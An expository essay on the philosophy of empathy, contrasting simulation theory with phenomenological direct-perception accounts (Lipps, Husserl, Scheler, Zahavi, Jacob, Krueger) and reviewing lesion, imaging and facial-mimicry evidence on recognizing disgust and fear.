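# Empathy as Direct Perception or as Simulation: Whether the Two Feelings Must Match, and Edith Stein's Three-Step Account

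## What simulation theorists and phenomenologists disagree about

Empathy is the capacity to understand, and on some definitions to share, what another person feels. The word covers everything from knowing that a friend is upset to feeling upset along with her. Philosophers of mind have argued for over a century about whether a person who empathizes (the empathizer) must undergo something like the feeling of the person she empathizes with (the target). Simulation theorists, who hold that people understand others by using their own minds as a model, generally say yes. Phenomenologists, who follow Edmund Husserl in starting from a close description of experience as people live through it, mostly say no. They hold that the empathizer can experience the target's feeling in its expression without having a matching feeling of her own.

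Monika Dullstein begins her 2013 paper *Direct perception and simulation* with a puzzle about this dispute. Both sides claim the word "empathy" for their own theory, though rival theories do not usually share a central concept. Karsten Stueber wrote in 2006 that simulation theorists were defending empathy in a variety of forms. In the same year Alvin Goldman, a leading simulation theorist, treated "simulation theory" and "empathy theory" as two names for one position. But in 2001 Dan Zahavi, who argues against simulation theory from the phenomenological side, had already described an "empathic approach" on which we experience the feelings of others more or less directly.

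### From Einfühlung to "empathy"

The disagreement may come partly from the history of the word "empathy", whose meaning has changed more than once. Eighteenth-century writers in English spoke of "sympathy", as David Hume did when he called the minds of men "mirrors to one another". The German Romantics wrote of feeling oneself into nature, and in 1873 Robert Vischer turned the verb into a technical noun, Einfühlung ("feeling into"), in a study of how people perceive form. Vischer was thinking of clouds and trees, and Greiner's *1909* recounts how he described an observer mentally climbing a fir tree and lending it the movement of her own body.

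Theodor Lipps, a philosopher and psychologist in Munich, first used the concept of empathy to explain optical illusions, which he thought arise because we project living activity into lines and shapes. He later applied it to people. In *The knowledge of other egos* (1907), he called it a basic concept of psychology and sociology because he now took it to explain how anyone knows that other minds exist.

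Many accounts credit the English word "empathy" to the psychologist Edward Titchener, who used it for Einfühlung in lectures he published in 1909. According to Susan Lanzoni's history of the concept, reviewed in *Understanding Others* in History of the Human Sciences, both Titchener and James Ward of Cambridge used it in 1908. Lanzoni (2012), in *Empathy in Translation*, found that in Titchener's laboratory at Cornell the word meant projecting imagined bodily movements, and the feelings that go with them, into an object, rather than understanding other minds. Titchener wrote of acting out pride or stateliness "in the mind's muscles". The sense that philosophers now debate is the one Lipps gave to the German word.

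### An angry colleague

A woman comes out of her manager's office with a red face and a tight jaw, and shuts the door harder than she needs to. The man at the next desk knows at once that she is angry. Simulation theorists and phenomenologists disagree about how he knows.

Theory-theorists answer that he applies a theory, a stock of generalizations about how situations, mental states and behaviour are related. He uses it to infer the mental state that would explain what he sees, and he need not feel anything in the process. Some theory-theorists think the theory is innate, while others think children build it up much as scientists build theirs. Simulation theorists think he needs much less theory, because he can experiment with his own mind. He may imagine himself in her position, or his own face may begin to take on her expression. Something like anger then arises in him, and he ascribes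 it to her.

Zahavi (2010), in *Empathy, Embodiment and Interpersonal Understanding*, objects that the two theories share a questionable assumption. Both treat the woman's anger as hidden, so the man needs some device to get from her visible body to her invisible state of mind. On the phenomenological, or direct-perception, account, he needs no such device because he sees the anger in her face and in the way she handles the door. This differs both from seeing the colour of her jacket and from having the anger himself. Zahavi argues that living through a mental state is only one way of experiencing it, and that seeing it in someone else's expression is another. He considers the difference essential, because if the man had the same access to her anger as she has, it would be his anger and not hers.

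All three accounts agree that the man ascribes anger to the woman. Philosophers use the term "mindreading" for ascribing a mental state to someone, by whatever means and with or without feeling anything. Jensen and Moran (2012), in *Introduction*, point out that the term, defined this way, is neutral between the theories. It names what each of them sets out to explain.

Several other reactions to the same woman are easy to confuse with empathy. Emotional contagion is catching another person's feeling, with or without being aware that it is theirs. Zahavi's example is a person who walks into a bar and gets swept up in the jolly mood, perhaps without noticing anyone in particular or knowing what the fun is about. If the man at the desk grew irritable that afternoon and never connected it with his colleague, that would be contagion. Sympathy is feeling sorry for someone or concerned about her,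 whatever she feels. The man may feel sorry for the woman while she feels furious.

In real situations, these responses tend to occur together. Stueber, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, imagines a guest at the funeral of a friend's child. The guest catches the sadness in the room, imagines how the family feels and feels sorry for them, and may also be distressed at having to attend such a sad event when there are important personal matters to deal with. A psychologist who measures "empathy" at such a moment would therefore find it hard to know which of these responses they had measured.

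Simulation theorists add the isomorphism condition, also known as the interpersonal similarity condition, to the bare notion of mindreading. It requires the empathizer's state to be relevantly similar to the target's. The two states might be similar in how they feel, in what they are about (their intentional object), or only in the brain activity that underlies them. Writers who accept the condition do not all mean the same kind of similarity, so an objection to one version may not apply to another.

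They also differ over whether the similar state is supposed to occur at the personal or the subpersonal level. The personal level covers what a person does or experiences, such as deliberately picturing what it would be like to face that manager, while the subpersonal level covers processes in the brain or cognitive system that the person is unaware of. Among simulation theorists, Goldman has stressed conscious imagination, whereas the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese proposes an automatic neural process.

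The distinction matters because simulation can occur in the brain without being part of the experience. The man might see the anger immediately, without any imagining or inference he could report, while his brain did something that deserves to be called simulation. So a phenomenologist cannot refute Gallese merely by observing that people do not notice themselves simulating, and Gallese cannot refute a careful description of the man's experience by pointing to his neurons. Jensen and Moran raise a separate question about justification. Someone can form a belief about another person's anger without inferring it and still, if challenged, have to defend the belief by arguing that anger best explains the person's behavior. "Direct" can therefore mean at least three things: no conscious inference or simulation, none in the brain either, or no need of an inference to justify the belief. A philosopher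 may accept one of these and reject the others.

### The argument from analogy, and what Lipps put in its place

When Lipps wrote, the standard account of how we know other minds was an argument from analogy, which philosophers usually trace to John Stuart Mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Another person shows behaviour of type B.
2. In my own case, a mental state of type M causes behaviour of type B.
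3. Her outward behaviour is like mine, so its inner cause is like mine too.
4. Therefore a mental state of type M causes her behaviour.

A common complaint is that this generalizes from a single case. Lipps had more radical complaints.

The second step needs a link between my anger and the look of an angry face, but I rarely see my own face when I am angry. I feel its muscles and skin, whereas I know your angry face by sight. Lipps thought that I learn what my anger looks like from other people's faces, which would reverse the argument. This objection seems to me less damaging than it looks, since I can see plenty of my own behaviour, such as a clenched fist.

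A defender can make the argument using fists as the example instead of faces, and Lipps himself was willing to set the point aside and continue.

Lipps's deeper objection is that an analogy cannot take me from my own anger to an anger that somebody else feels. If I have seen smoke together with fire and now see smoke again, I think of fire again, the same sort of thing as before. By the same reasoning, if I have found a certain gesture together with my anger and now see the gesture again, I should think of my anger again. But I am not angry, so the expectation fails, just as it would if I looked behind the smoke and found no fire. To think of somebody else's anger instead, I would already need the idea of another subject, which the argument was meant to supply. Lipps adds that a gesture expresses anger, in that the anger seems to lie in it, whereas smoke does not express fire.

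His own model relies on two impulses. One is the impulse to imitate, for which his example is yawning. I see you yawn and feel a pull to yawn myself, even if manners stop me. The other is the impulse to express, since my anger pushes of itself towards the angry face. Put them together and the man at the desk goes through something like this:

1. He sees the woman's expression and feels an instinctive tendency to produce it himself, whether or not his face moves.
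2. In his own past that expression went with anger, so the tendency revives the feeling.
3. He projects the feeling onto her, and it appears to him as something that lies in her face.

He does not notice these as separate steps. For Lipps, seeing the face and grasping the anger are a single act. Jardine and Szanto (2017), in *Empathy in the Phenomenological Tradition*, add that the revived anger is at first only a representation, something like a memory, and grows into a full feeling if nothing prevents it.

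The phenomenologists accepted Lipps's criticism of analogy and agreed that empathy is a basic kind of experience, irreducible to inference. But they rejected his account of where the feeling comes from. Lipps held that we cannot perceive anger with the senses and that "what these words mean we know only from ourselves". In an earlier text, quoted by Zahavi, he concluded that other people are, psychologically considered, "duplications of myself". Husserl, Max Scheler and Husserl's student Edith Stein all thought this gets the direction of empathy wrong, because empathy is about the other person.

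They also had more specific objections. The revived feeling can explain the man's knowledge only if it comes before he recognizes the woman's anger, and Husserl doubted that anyone must first become furious to see the fury in an attacker's face. Scheler remarked that we can tell from a dog's wagging tail that it is glad to see us, though we have no tail and cannot imitate the movement. The revived feeling is also, so far, only the man's own. Lipps may therefore have explained how the man becomes angry, which would be a theory of contagion, but not how he knows that the woman is angry.

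The last complaint seems the strongest, because Lipps himself raised the same objection to the argument from analogy. Analogy could give me only my own anger a second time, and imitation seems to give no more than that. Lipps answers that projection happens by instinct, but this is a weak answer, since he had written a few pages earlier that nobody ever explained anything by calling it an instinct. It is less clear whether the complaint also applies to present-day simulation theorists. Goldman describes a routine of simulation plus projection that is close to Lipps's, and Zahavi presses the objection against him. But a theorist who already grants that people have the concept of another's anger, and asks only how they apply it on a given occasion, has less to explain than Lipps had.

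### One phenomenon or two

Dullstein sees two ways to make sense of rival camps that both build on empathy.

Simulation theorists and phenomenologists may mean the same thing by "empathy" and disagree about its mechanism. Both would then be explaining how the man comes to know that the woman is angry, one by simulation and the other by direct perception. Evidence could support either side by showing whether a matching state occurs in him at all, whether it comes before the recognition, and whether people who cannot produce the state also fail to recognize it in others. This diagnosis fits Goldman and Zahavi fairly well, since Goldman regards mindreading as an extended form of empathy and Zahavi uses "empathy" for our most basic understanding of other people. Dullstein finds the same framing implicit in how the philosophers Frédérique de Vignemont and Pierre Jacob contrast their own simulation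 account with Zahavi's.

Alternatively, the camps may be using one word for two phenomena. The man can easily notice that the woman is angry without going on to imagine her situation from the inside until he feels some of the anger himself. If Zahavi is describing the noticing, and de Vignemont and Jacob (who set five conditions on empathy, including the isomorphism condition) are describing the imagining, then both accounts could be true. The two mechanisms would not be rivals, though there would still be a question about how noticing and imagining are related. The word is certainly used loosely enough for this to happen, since the psychologist Daniel Batson, whom Greiner quotes, listed eight distinct phenomena that go by the name.

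But looseness in general does not show that these writers are talking past each other, and some pairs of them may be while others are not. For de Vignemont and Jacob, the answer depends largely on whether they mean their account to cover the moment when the man first becomes aware of the anger, or only what he may do afterwards.

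## A person writhing in pain: the case for direct perception

The direct-perception account is mainly about that first moment of awareness. To show what is special about it, Zahavi's *Empathy and direct social perception* borrows two cases from the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker. In the first, you see a man writhing in pain. In the second, you see a bottle of painkillers and an empty glass beside his bed and conclude that he has been in pain. You learn about his pain in both cases, but you have to infer it only in the second. Zahavi holds that nobody could know of another person's pain more directly than by seeing him writhe.

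### What "direct" means

Zahavi concedes that philosophers have no established use of "direct", so he defines the word himself. On his definition, your awareness of the man's pain is direct if your experience is primarily about the pain, without an intermediary that you attend to first, and if you experience the pain as actually present. He compares reading about Angel Falls in Venezuela, looking at a photograph of it, and standing in front of it. Most people would call the last of these the most direct way of getting to know the waterfall.

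Zahavi's examples of indirect knowledge include reasoning that a woman is upset because somebody has torn up the letter she received, and that a man is drunk because a dozen empty beer bottles surround him. He also includes the thought that someone must be furious because I would be furious if people treated me that way, which is a simple case of conscious simulation.

The writhing man and the painkiller bottle differ in more than directness, though. The pain you infer from the bottle is over, and the bottle is not something the man does. A critic could accept the contrast and still say that writhing is just better evidence of pain. But a fast pulse is a bodily effect of the pain and happens at the same time, and nobody claims to see pain in the number on the monitor. So writhing does seem special in some way beyond being recent and close at hand, and phenomenologists have described this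 in two quite different ways.

### Scheler's smile and Husserl's house

Max Scheler took the perceptual claim literally. In *The Nature of Sympathy*, he writes that we believe ourselves to be directly acquainted with a person's joy in his laughter, his shame in his blushing and his rage in the gnashing of his teeth. Krueger (2018), in *Direct Social Perception*, quotes this passage as perhaps the canonical statement of the view. Scheler anticipates the objection that this cannot be perception, because perception is a complex of physical sensations and nobody has a sensation of another mind. He replies that the objector should drop this theory of perception and attend to "the phenomenological facts".

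León (2013), in *Experiential Other-Directness*, quotes Scheler's remark that ordinary external perception can give me an impression of every part of a body, however small, without my ever coming upon "the unity of a smile". Wittgenstein made the related observation, which Krueger also quotes, that we can describe a face as sad or bored when we cannot describe its features any other way. If we worked out the sadness from the features, we would expect to know the features first.

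Scheler does not require the observer to share the emotion. *I Feel You*, a defence of his account, describes empathy in his sense as a kind of feeling that makes us immediately aware of other people's emotions but is not itself an emotion.

These observations count against conscious inference, but they don't establish the literal claim. People also recognize a friend's voice without being able to describe it, and that doesn't show how they do it. Scheler starts from what we believe ourselves to be acquainted with, but we say just as readily that we can see a shop has gone out of business, even though we infer it.

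Husserl was more cautious. He writes in *Cartesian Meditations* that we do say another person stands before us "in person", but that strictly speaking we have no original experience of his mental life. If we did, it would be ours and not his. Husserl therefore needs a way for something to be part of what we perceive without our strictly seeing it, and he calls this appresentation.

Jardine, in *Husserl and Stein on the Phenomenology of Empathy*, explains the idea using the example of a house. From the street you see the front and perhaps, through the windows, parts of some rooms. Yet you experience a house and not just a façade, because you experience the hidden sides as being there too, without having to infer them. In the same way, on Husserl's account, when you see the man writhing, you experience his pain as being there along with the movement.

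Husserl also explains how a body comes to look like a living, feeling one. My own body is the only one I experience from the inside. When I encounter another body that resembles it, the two form a pair in my experience, whether or not I pay attention to this, and the sense "living body" passes from mine to the other. Husserl insists that this is not an argument from analogy. Similarly, a child who has understood what scissors are for sees other scissors as scissors at a glance, without remembering the first ones or comparing them.

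Like Lipps, Husserl uses my own case as the model for understanding other people. But in his account I transfer the general sense of being a living body to the other person, and no particular feeling has to arise in me. He also rejects Lipps's description of other people as duplicates of myself.

The comparison with the house breaks down in one important respect, because you can walk round a house to see its back, but walking round the man won't bring his pain into view in the same way. Jardine points out that when you look at another person, both the far side of his body and his experience are out of sight. You will see the far side if he turns over, but his experience stays out of sight whatever either of you does.

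Further behaviour that fits the man's pain takes the place of the walk round the house. For example, he groans when someone touches his side and relaxes once the injection works. According to Husserl, if his behaviour stopped fitting together, we would come to experience him as only a pseudo-organism. Husserl compares this with memory. I can't look at yesterday again, but I can confirm what I remember through further memories that agree with it.

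Someone who had inferred the pain as the best explanation of the writhing would also look for behaviour that fits. So Husserl's account of how we confirm the pain does little to separate him from the theory-theorists, and the difference has to lie in what the experience is like to begin with. Husserl's account is also in some tension with Zahavi's definition of "direct", which requires that we experience the pain as actually present, whereas for Husserl it is a "there too" which can never become an "itself-there".

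Smith (2010), in *Seeing Other People*, nevertheless builds a perceptual account of other minds by combining Husserl's idea with functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. As Krueger reports Smith's view, another's misery can be visually present to us even though only the frown is visually presented. Krueger objects that we would then still see only behaviour, and the misery would be as hidden as opponents of direct perception claim. Smith's view is weaker than Scheler's, but whether it is too weak depends on how far the comparison with the house holds. We say that we see a house when we see its front, partly because the front is part of the house, and it is less obvious that writhing is part of pain.

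### Jacob's dilemma

Pierre Jacob centred a 2011 critique on whether a person's expressive behaviour constitutes her emotion. If it does, anyone who sees the behaviour sees the emotion, but the emotion is then a piece of behaviour, which is behaviourism. If it does not, someone who sees the behaviour has not perceived the emotion.

Zahavi replies that he knows of no phenomenologist who thinks there is nothing more to the mind than behaviour. He thinks the real question is whether expressive behaviour has psychological meaning of its own or gets all its meaning from hidden states. He considers Jacob's remark that behaviour can "betray" an emotion. A twitching eye may betray a poker player's nerves, but it would be strange to say that the scream of a patient cut open without an anaesthetic betrays his pain, or that a mother's embrace betrays her affection.

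Zahavi gives two arguments for this. If we saw behaviour as psychologically meaningless, like falling snow, we would have no reason to look for a psychological explanation of it. And if I ascribed pain to myself only from an inner feeling, and to others only from their movements, it would be unclear why I should think I was ascribing the same thing to both.

These are good reasons to think that people find behaviour meaningful from the start, but they don't show that people see the pain. A letter is also meaningful to its reader at first glance, and the reader doesn't see the writer's grief. Jardine would object to this comparison because, on Husserl's account, we experience the person as a single whole, and the body is not a sign of an absent mind. But Jacob disputes a claim close to this one.

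A malingerer can writhe without being in pain, which raises a similar difficulty. Zahavi answers that such cases are exceptions, and that an experience is still an experience even if we can be deceived. He also mentions the philosopher Søren Overgaard's proposal that real and feigned anger are different kinds of process, even when no onlooker could tell the movements apart. The proposal is coherent, and we say something similar about lemons and wax lemons, but it means the onlooker can't tell from his experience alone whether the anger is real.

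### Expressions as parts of emotions

Krueger answers the dilemma more directly. "Constitutes" can mean "is the same as", which would be behaviourism, or "is a part of", as the tip is part of an iceberg. On his view, some emotions are hybrids, with inner parts, such as neural processes and the way the emotion feels, and outer parts, such as a scowl or a clenched fist. Someone who sees the scowl sees part of the anger but not the rest. Krueger and Overgaard had already defended this perceptual account of other minds in their article *Seeing Subjectivity*.

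Krueger's evidence comes from people who lack or have lost the means of expression. People with Moebius syndrome are born with facial paralysis on both sides, and many describe muted emotional lives. One told an interviewer, "I sort of think happy or think sad". Another said that she had no emotion as a child and learned to feel by copying the gestures she saw on a holiday in Spain. Since people paralysed from birth have nothing to compare their feelings with, Krueger also cites people who were paralysed later. A man with Bell's palsy described an "emotional limbo" that lifted as his face recovered over several months. People with severe spinal cord injuries report weaker fear and anger.

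But this evidence fits a causal account equally well. If signals from the face strengthen the feeling, then a paralysed face will weaken it, even if the expression is not part of the emotion. Coffee, for example, makes people alert without being part of their alertness. Krueger compares expressions to an engine's spark plugs, which are part of the engine, but we can't tell from the reports which comparison is right. He does not claim that the reports establish the view.

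Krueger defends the view that behaviour is part of an emotion against two objections. Ken Aizawa points to surgical patients who received a paralysing drug without a proper anaesthetic and lay awake in great pain, unable to move. Krueger replies that we should expect such cases if behaviour is only a part, since the inner parts can continue without it. William McNeill objects that seeing a part is not always seeing the whole, since someone can see a few trees without seeing the wood. Krueger, following Overgaard, replies that a wood is a mere collection, whereas an emotion is more like an organized object with important parts. Seeing the main buildings of the University of Exeter counts as seeing the university, though seeing one pebble from the campus does not.

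The hybrid view must therefore hold that a mental state can exist without its expression, to answer Aizawa, and that the expression is still an important part of the state, to answer McNeill. These claims are compatible, just as a university could lose one of its main buildings and survive. But they make the view more plausible for some states than for others. Joy without any smile or lightness of movement may well be diminished, whereas the patients on the operating table seem to have had their pain in full. Krueger cites evidence that grimacing can make pain feel more intense, but that makes writhing at most a minor part of pain. The hybrid view is thus a rather poor fit for the example Zahavi uses to introduce direct perception.

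León shares the phenomenologists' starting point but raises a different objection. If a gesture is a visible part of an emotion in the way that one side is a visible part of a tomato, then the gesture should have hidden aspects that we could inspect by moving around it. León thinks that when we inspect a gesture this way, we experience it as a thing and no longer as a gesture. He concludes that our experience of other people needs its own standard of directness, taken from neither the perception of objects nor self-awareness. He may overstate the contrast, because people do step around someone to see whether she is crying, and they still see her tears as an expression of emotion.

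Others have taken firmer positions on each side. García Rodríguez, in *How emotions are perceived*, claims that we can perceive other people's emotions directly and completely, including how they feel. He compares this to perceiving a Gestalt, an organized whole such as a melody or a figure, and denies that his view leads to behaviourism. His claim is much stronger than Zahavi's, which is only that some aspects of some states can be perceived. Smortchkova (2022) argues that when we see a happy expression, we do not perceive the happiness. In *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences* (2015), Jacob still found it "unnecessarily contentious" to assume that anyone could perceive another's experience.

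### A disgusted face

Jacob also has an argument that does not depend on what emotions are made of. Facial expressions of disgust and pain can look much alike, and to tell them apart we often need to know what is going on around the person. He argues that if we rely on such cues, we are not directly acquainted with the emotion. He even doubts that ordinary perception is direct by this standard, since I can recognize a car as mine only if I already know a good deal about it.

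Zahavi grants that context matters but denies that it makes the experience indirect. We see every object in some setting, and the setting affects how it looks. An expert who drinks a 1982 Château Margaux picks out flavours that a novice misses, but we wouldn't say that the expert tastes the wine less directly. Seeing an object as a trocar, a pointed surgical instrument, takes a lot of background knowledge, but you still see it directly. Zahavi uses "direct" as the opposite of "mediated", so an experience can be both direct and contextual.

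This seems right as far as it goes, but context can help us recognize disgust in two ways. It can change how the face looks, so that once you notice the spoiled milk the man simply looks disgusted. Or we can use it as a premise, reasoning that the face might show pain or disgust, but there is spoiled milk on the table, so it is probably disgust. Zahavi's examples cover only the first case. Jacob's argument depends on the second, and he has not shown that we always recognize disgust that way. Presumably both happen, and the same person may do either on different occasions.

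Context also creates a problem that Zahavi does not discuss. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Philosophy of Emotions* (2024), Leda Berio points out that we are more likely to read a negative emotion as fear if we think the person is a woman, and as anger if we think the person is a man. The woman who slams her manager's door might then seem angry to one colleague and frightened to another. Both colleagues' experiences could be direct in Zahavi's sense.

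For Husserl, as Jardine explains, perceiving something gives us a reason to believe in it that merely imagining it does not. I have much better grounds for believing that a thief is taking my bicycle when I look out of the window and see a stranger riding off on it than when I only imagine it. If a stereotype has helped to make the woman look frightened, her looking frightened is a weaker reason to think that she is.

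### Must direct access be first-person access?

Frédérique de Vignemont objects to talk of direct access on other grounds. She takes it to mean access to other people's states "as if they were one's own", which nobody has. Zahavi agrees, but he counts seeing a state in someone's expression as another way of experiencing it, so he sees no reason to judge directness by the standard of self-awareness.

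Zahavi also argues that it makes sense to call knowledge indirect only if we can contrast it with something more direct. This looks doubtful as a general rule, since geologists know about the Earth's core indirectly, through earthquake waves, and have no more direct method. But they can at least describe a more direct method, which would be to go there and look. The only candidate for a more direct way of knowing another person's pain is to have the pain, and then it would no longer be another person's. So Zahavi is right that the difference between feeling and seeing does not by itself make seeing second best. This does not show that we see the pain, however, because someone who thinks we always infer it can accept the same point.

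### Knowing that someone has a mind

Much of the dispute so far concerns how we tell which mental state a person is in. Zahavi thinks that phenomenologists have also been asking how we recognize that someone has a mind, a question that simulation theorists and theory-theorists have mostly neglected. People often wonder whether others like them or are telling the truth, but hardly ever whether others have minds. The phenomenologist Aron Gurwitsch remarked that we never have to decide whether the people we pass in the street are real people or automatons.

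The distinction predates the present debate and is not confined to phenomenologists. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) discusses Nathalie Duddington, who argued in 1918 that we know other minds as directly as we know physical things. She separated knowing that another mind exists from knowing what it thinks or feels. She wrote that we often "immediately perceive the presence of a mind" and can discern nothing further about it.

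Zahavi uses the distinction against the argument from context. We may need to see the spoiled milk to tell whether the man is disgusted or in pain, but not to tell that he is conscious. This is persuasive, though a good waxwork can briefly fool us, especially in a dim museum. We are much more certain that other minds exist than that any particular figure has one.

The distinction also limits what the defender of direct perception can claim. Seeing that the man is in pain means identifying a particular state, so we can't assume it is as certain as our belief that he has a mind. A simulation theorist could accept that we perceive minds directly and still insist that we need simulation to find out what someone is thinking or feeling. Zahavi claims that the kinds of mindreading that simulation theorists and theory-theorists describe presuppose a more direct understanding of others, and he says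 he is not offering a replacement for them. This brings him close to the suggestion in *Direct perception and simulation* that the two camps have given empathy different roles.

It is less clear how to test his claim. According to *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian* (2025), researchers still have no widely agreed programme for studying social perception as direct. The paper sorts existing proposals into three strategies. Some researchers call for experiments. Others, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, want to keep the analyst's description of an action separate from the agent's own perspective on it. A third group treats emotions as patterns that extend across space and time, much as García Rodríguez does. The paper recommends pursuing all three within the framework of James Gibson, the psychologist who held that perceivers pick up information from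 their surroundings without inferring what is there.

Zahavi allows that unconscious processes, possibly including simulation, make direct perception possible. But he asks his opponents to stop arguing from sophisticated cases, such as working out what someone falsely believes, and to show that even our sensitivity to the emotion in a face depends on inference or simulation.

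## Patients who cannot recognize disgust or fear: the case for simulation in reading faces

Simulation theorists think that certain brain-injured patients meet this demand. The best known is NK, a 25-year-old man whose stroke damaged his insula, a region of cortex folded behind the temples, and the neighbouring putamen. The neuroscientist Andrew Calder and his colleagues tested him in 2000 alongside 20 adults with uninjured brains. Bower reports in *Man’s brain incurs disgusting loss* that when NK looked at photographs of faces showing seven emotions, he made frequent mistakes only with disgust. He also failed to recognize sounds of disgust such as retching, though he usually linked laughter to happiness.

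NK then answered a questionnaire about revolting situations, such as eating chocolate shaped like feces, and reported much milder disgust than the other adults did. His answers about fear and anger were normal. He knew that a picture of a filthy toilet would disgust other people, so he still understood what disgust is.

Goldman thinks that simulation explains this pattern best. If we recognize disgust in a face by coming to feel some disgust ourselves, then someone who can barely feel it should have trouble recognizing it. A theory-theorist has to say that NK lost both much of his capacity for disgust and the part of his theory that covers how disgust looks and sounds. A single stroke could have caused both losses, because two unrelated abilities can depend on neighbouring tissue.

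An imaging experiment from 2003 makes this sort of accident less likely. Bruno Wicker and his colleagues scanned healthy volunteers while they inhaled disgusting smells and while they watched films of people sniffing a glass and looking disgusted. The smells and the films activated the same part of the anterior insula. This is a plausible place for disgust, since *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* locates the primary experience of taste in and around the anterior insula and reports that unpleasant odours activate a similar region. But a scanner averages over many neurons, so different neurons in the same area may have responded to the smells and the films. The volunteers may also have recognized the disgust in the films before they felt a little of it themselves.

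### The woman who did not look at the eyes

The case for simulation in recognizing fear began with SM, a woman who had lost both amygdalae, the small almond-shaped structures inside the temporal lobes. Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (1994), in *Impaired recognition of emotion in facial expressions*, found that she had trouble recognizing fear in faces but could still recognize people by their faces. When she rated how much of each emotion photographed faces showed, her ratings were abnormal for frightened faces and somewhat abnormal for angry and surprised ones. *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995) added that damage to only one amygdala did not have this effect.

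These findings concern recognition, but the argument for simulation also depends on a loss of felt fear. A man called NM provides better evidence that the two impairments occur together. He had damage to both amygdalae and difficulty recognizing fear in faces, voices and postures. He also scored abnormally on a questionnaire about his own fear, but not on similar ones about anger and disgust.

In 2005 Adolphs and other colleagues found a simpler explanation of SM's difficulty. She hardly looked at the eyes in the photographs, and fear shows largely in wide-open eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fear about as well as healthy people did, but her difficulty returned once they stopped reminding her. Her amygdalae were still damaged when she recognized fear, so she can't have needed them to produce fear in her each time.

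A simulation theorist could reply that SM produced some fear by other means, since amygdala damage does not always abolish fear. Another woman with damage to both amygdalae thought that youths who tried to mug her husband were joking around, but a mildly aggressive scene in a television drama terrified her. Yet if SM could still produce the fear she needed, a lack of fear can't explain her trouble with faces, and her case is no longer evidence for simulation. She also recognized fear in voices well, which is odd if she lacked the necessary feeling. NK's trouble is harder to explain by how he looked at faces, since looking differently would not have helped him recognize the sound of retching.

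Other patients with similar injuries vary a good deal. Of the nine people Adolphs and Tranel describe in *Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals with bilateral amygdala damage*, most had trouble recognizing several negative emotions as well as fear, but some performed normally. A later reanalysis found impairments in two of those who had seemed normal.

NK's pattern has also been hard to replicate. Holtmann, Bruchmann and colleagues (2020), in *Lateralized Deficits of Disgust Processing After Insula-Basal Ganglia Damage*, mention a patient who recognized and felt disgust normally despite damage similar in extent to NK's, but on the right side instead of the left. To find out whether the side matters, they tested four men with left-sided damage, four with right-sided damage, and 19 healthy men. No single test clearly separated the groups. When the tests were combined into one score,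 the men with left-sided damage scored lower than the healthy men on disgust, and those with right-sided damage scored higher. But the combined score includes both recognizing disgust and feeling it, so it doesn't show whether both are impaired in the same person.

In *Structural integrity of the insula and emotional facial recognition performance following stroke*, Klepzig, Domin and colleagues (2023) compared 29 stroke patients with 14 healthy people. The patients were worse at recognizing fear, anger and happiness, but not disgust. Damage around the left anterior insula was associated with poorer recognition. This suggests that the insula helps us read faces, but the argument from NK requires it to handle disgust in particular, which these results don't suggest.

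Electrical stimulation provides better evidence that the insula has a special link with disgust. Holtmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating the left insula made people worse at recognizing disgust but not other expressions. Stimulation is temporary and much more precise than a stroke, so it avoids many of the problems of studying brain-injured patients.

### Goldman's four models

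Even if we recognize disgust by way of our own disgust, it is still unclear how seeing a face could produce the right emotion in the observer. In *Simulation, projection and empathy*, Zahavi lists four models that Goldman considers. To compare them, imagine a man who watches his flatmate sniff a carton of milk and wrinkle her nose.

1. Generate and test. The man guesses that she is disgusted and produces a mild form of disgust in himself. He then checks whether the expression that this would give his own face matches hers. If it doesn't, he tries another emotion.
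2. Reverse simulation. His face copies hers, perhaps too slightly for anyone to see. The movement of his muscles then makes him feel some disgust.
3. Reverse simulation with an as-if loop. His face need not move. His brain represents how his face would feel if it wrinkled in the same way, and this representation produces the disgust.
4. Unmediated resonance. The sight of her wrinkled nose directly activates the neural basis of disgust in him, without any real or represented movement of his face.

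In each model he then identifies the emotion that has arisen in him and attributes it to her. In the first, the emotion produces the facial expression, as it normally does, while in reverse simulation the expression produces the emotion, much as in Lipps's account of imitation.

The generate-and-test model would be slow if the man had to try every emotion he knows. He can save time by starting from the milk, but if he already knows enough to guess disgust, the guess may account for most of the recognition. *Emotions and two senses of simulation* nevertheless calls the model highly promising because it lets us use expectations and background knowledge alongside what we see, though the paper later rejects it because it rests on a misconception of what emotions are. The paper also argues that direct simulation, driven by the face alone, is not enough for recognition, since our expectations and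 our norms for showing feelings affect how we read faces. This is a problem for unmediated resonance, which Goldman tends to prefer, because if disgust and pain can look alike, something besides the face has to determine which of them resonates.

### Faces that cannot move

Reverse simulation without the as-if loop is the easiest model to test, because it gives the facial muscles a role in recognition. People do mimic one another. Japee (2024), in *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception*, describes a study in which muscles around the mouth responded to happy faces, and muscles in the brow to angry ones, within 300 to 400 milliseconds. In another experiment, biting on a pen made it harder for people to recognize happiness. Japee concludes that facial mimicry contributes to recognition.

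Other results offer less support for simulation. *Facial mimicry, empathy, and emotion recognition* (Holland, O’Connell and Dziobek, 2021) combined 162 correlations from 28 studies and found that people who mimicked more were slightly more empathic but no better at recognizing emotions in faces. *Restricting facial mimicry does not impair emotion recognition* (Wołoszyn, Hohol and Winkielman, 2026) found no evidence that holding a pen in the mouth impaired recognition when people listened to emotional cries and musical sounds. Because this experiment used sounds, it does not contradict the earlier finding about happy faces.

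Amihai, Maer and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Facial Mimicry As a Skill That Predicts Emotion Recognition Performance*, measured how precisely people can copy an expression when asked to. Those who copy better also tend to recognize emotions better. But copying a face accurately requires seeing it accurately, so people who look closely at faces would presumably do well at both.

Reverse simulation also requires that moving the face bring on the emotion. The classic evidence was a study in which people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. Seventeen research groups tried to repeat the result and failed. Japee notes that a later meta-analysis did find that facial movement affects emotional experience, but the effect was small and variable. An effect like that is a weak basis for a process that is supposed to tell us, within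 a moment, what someone else is feeling.

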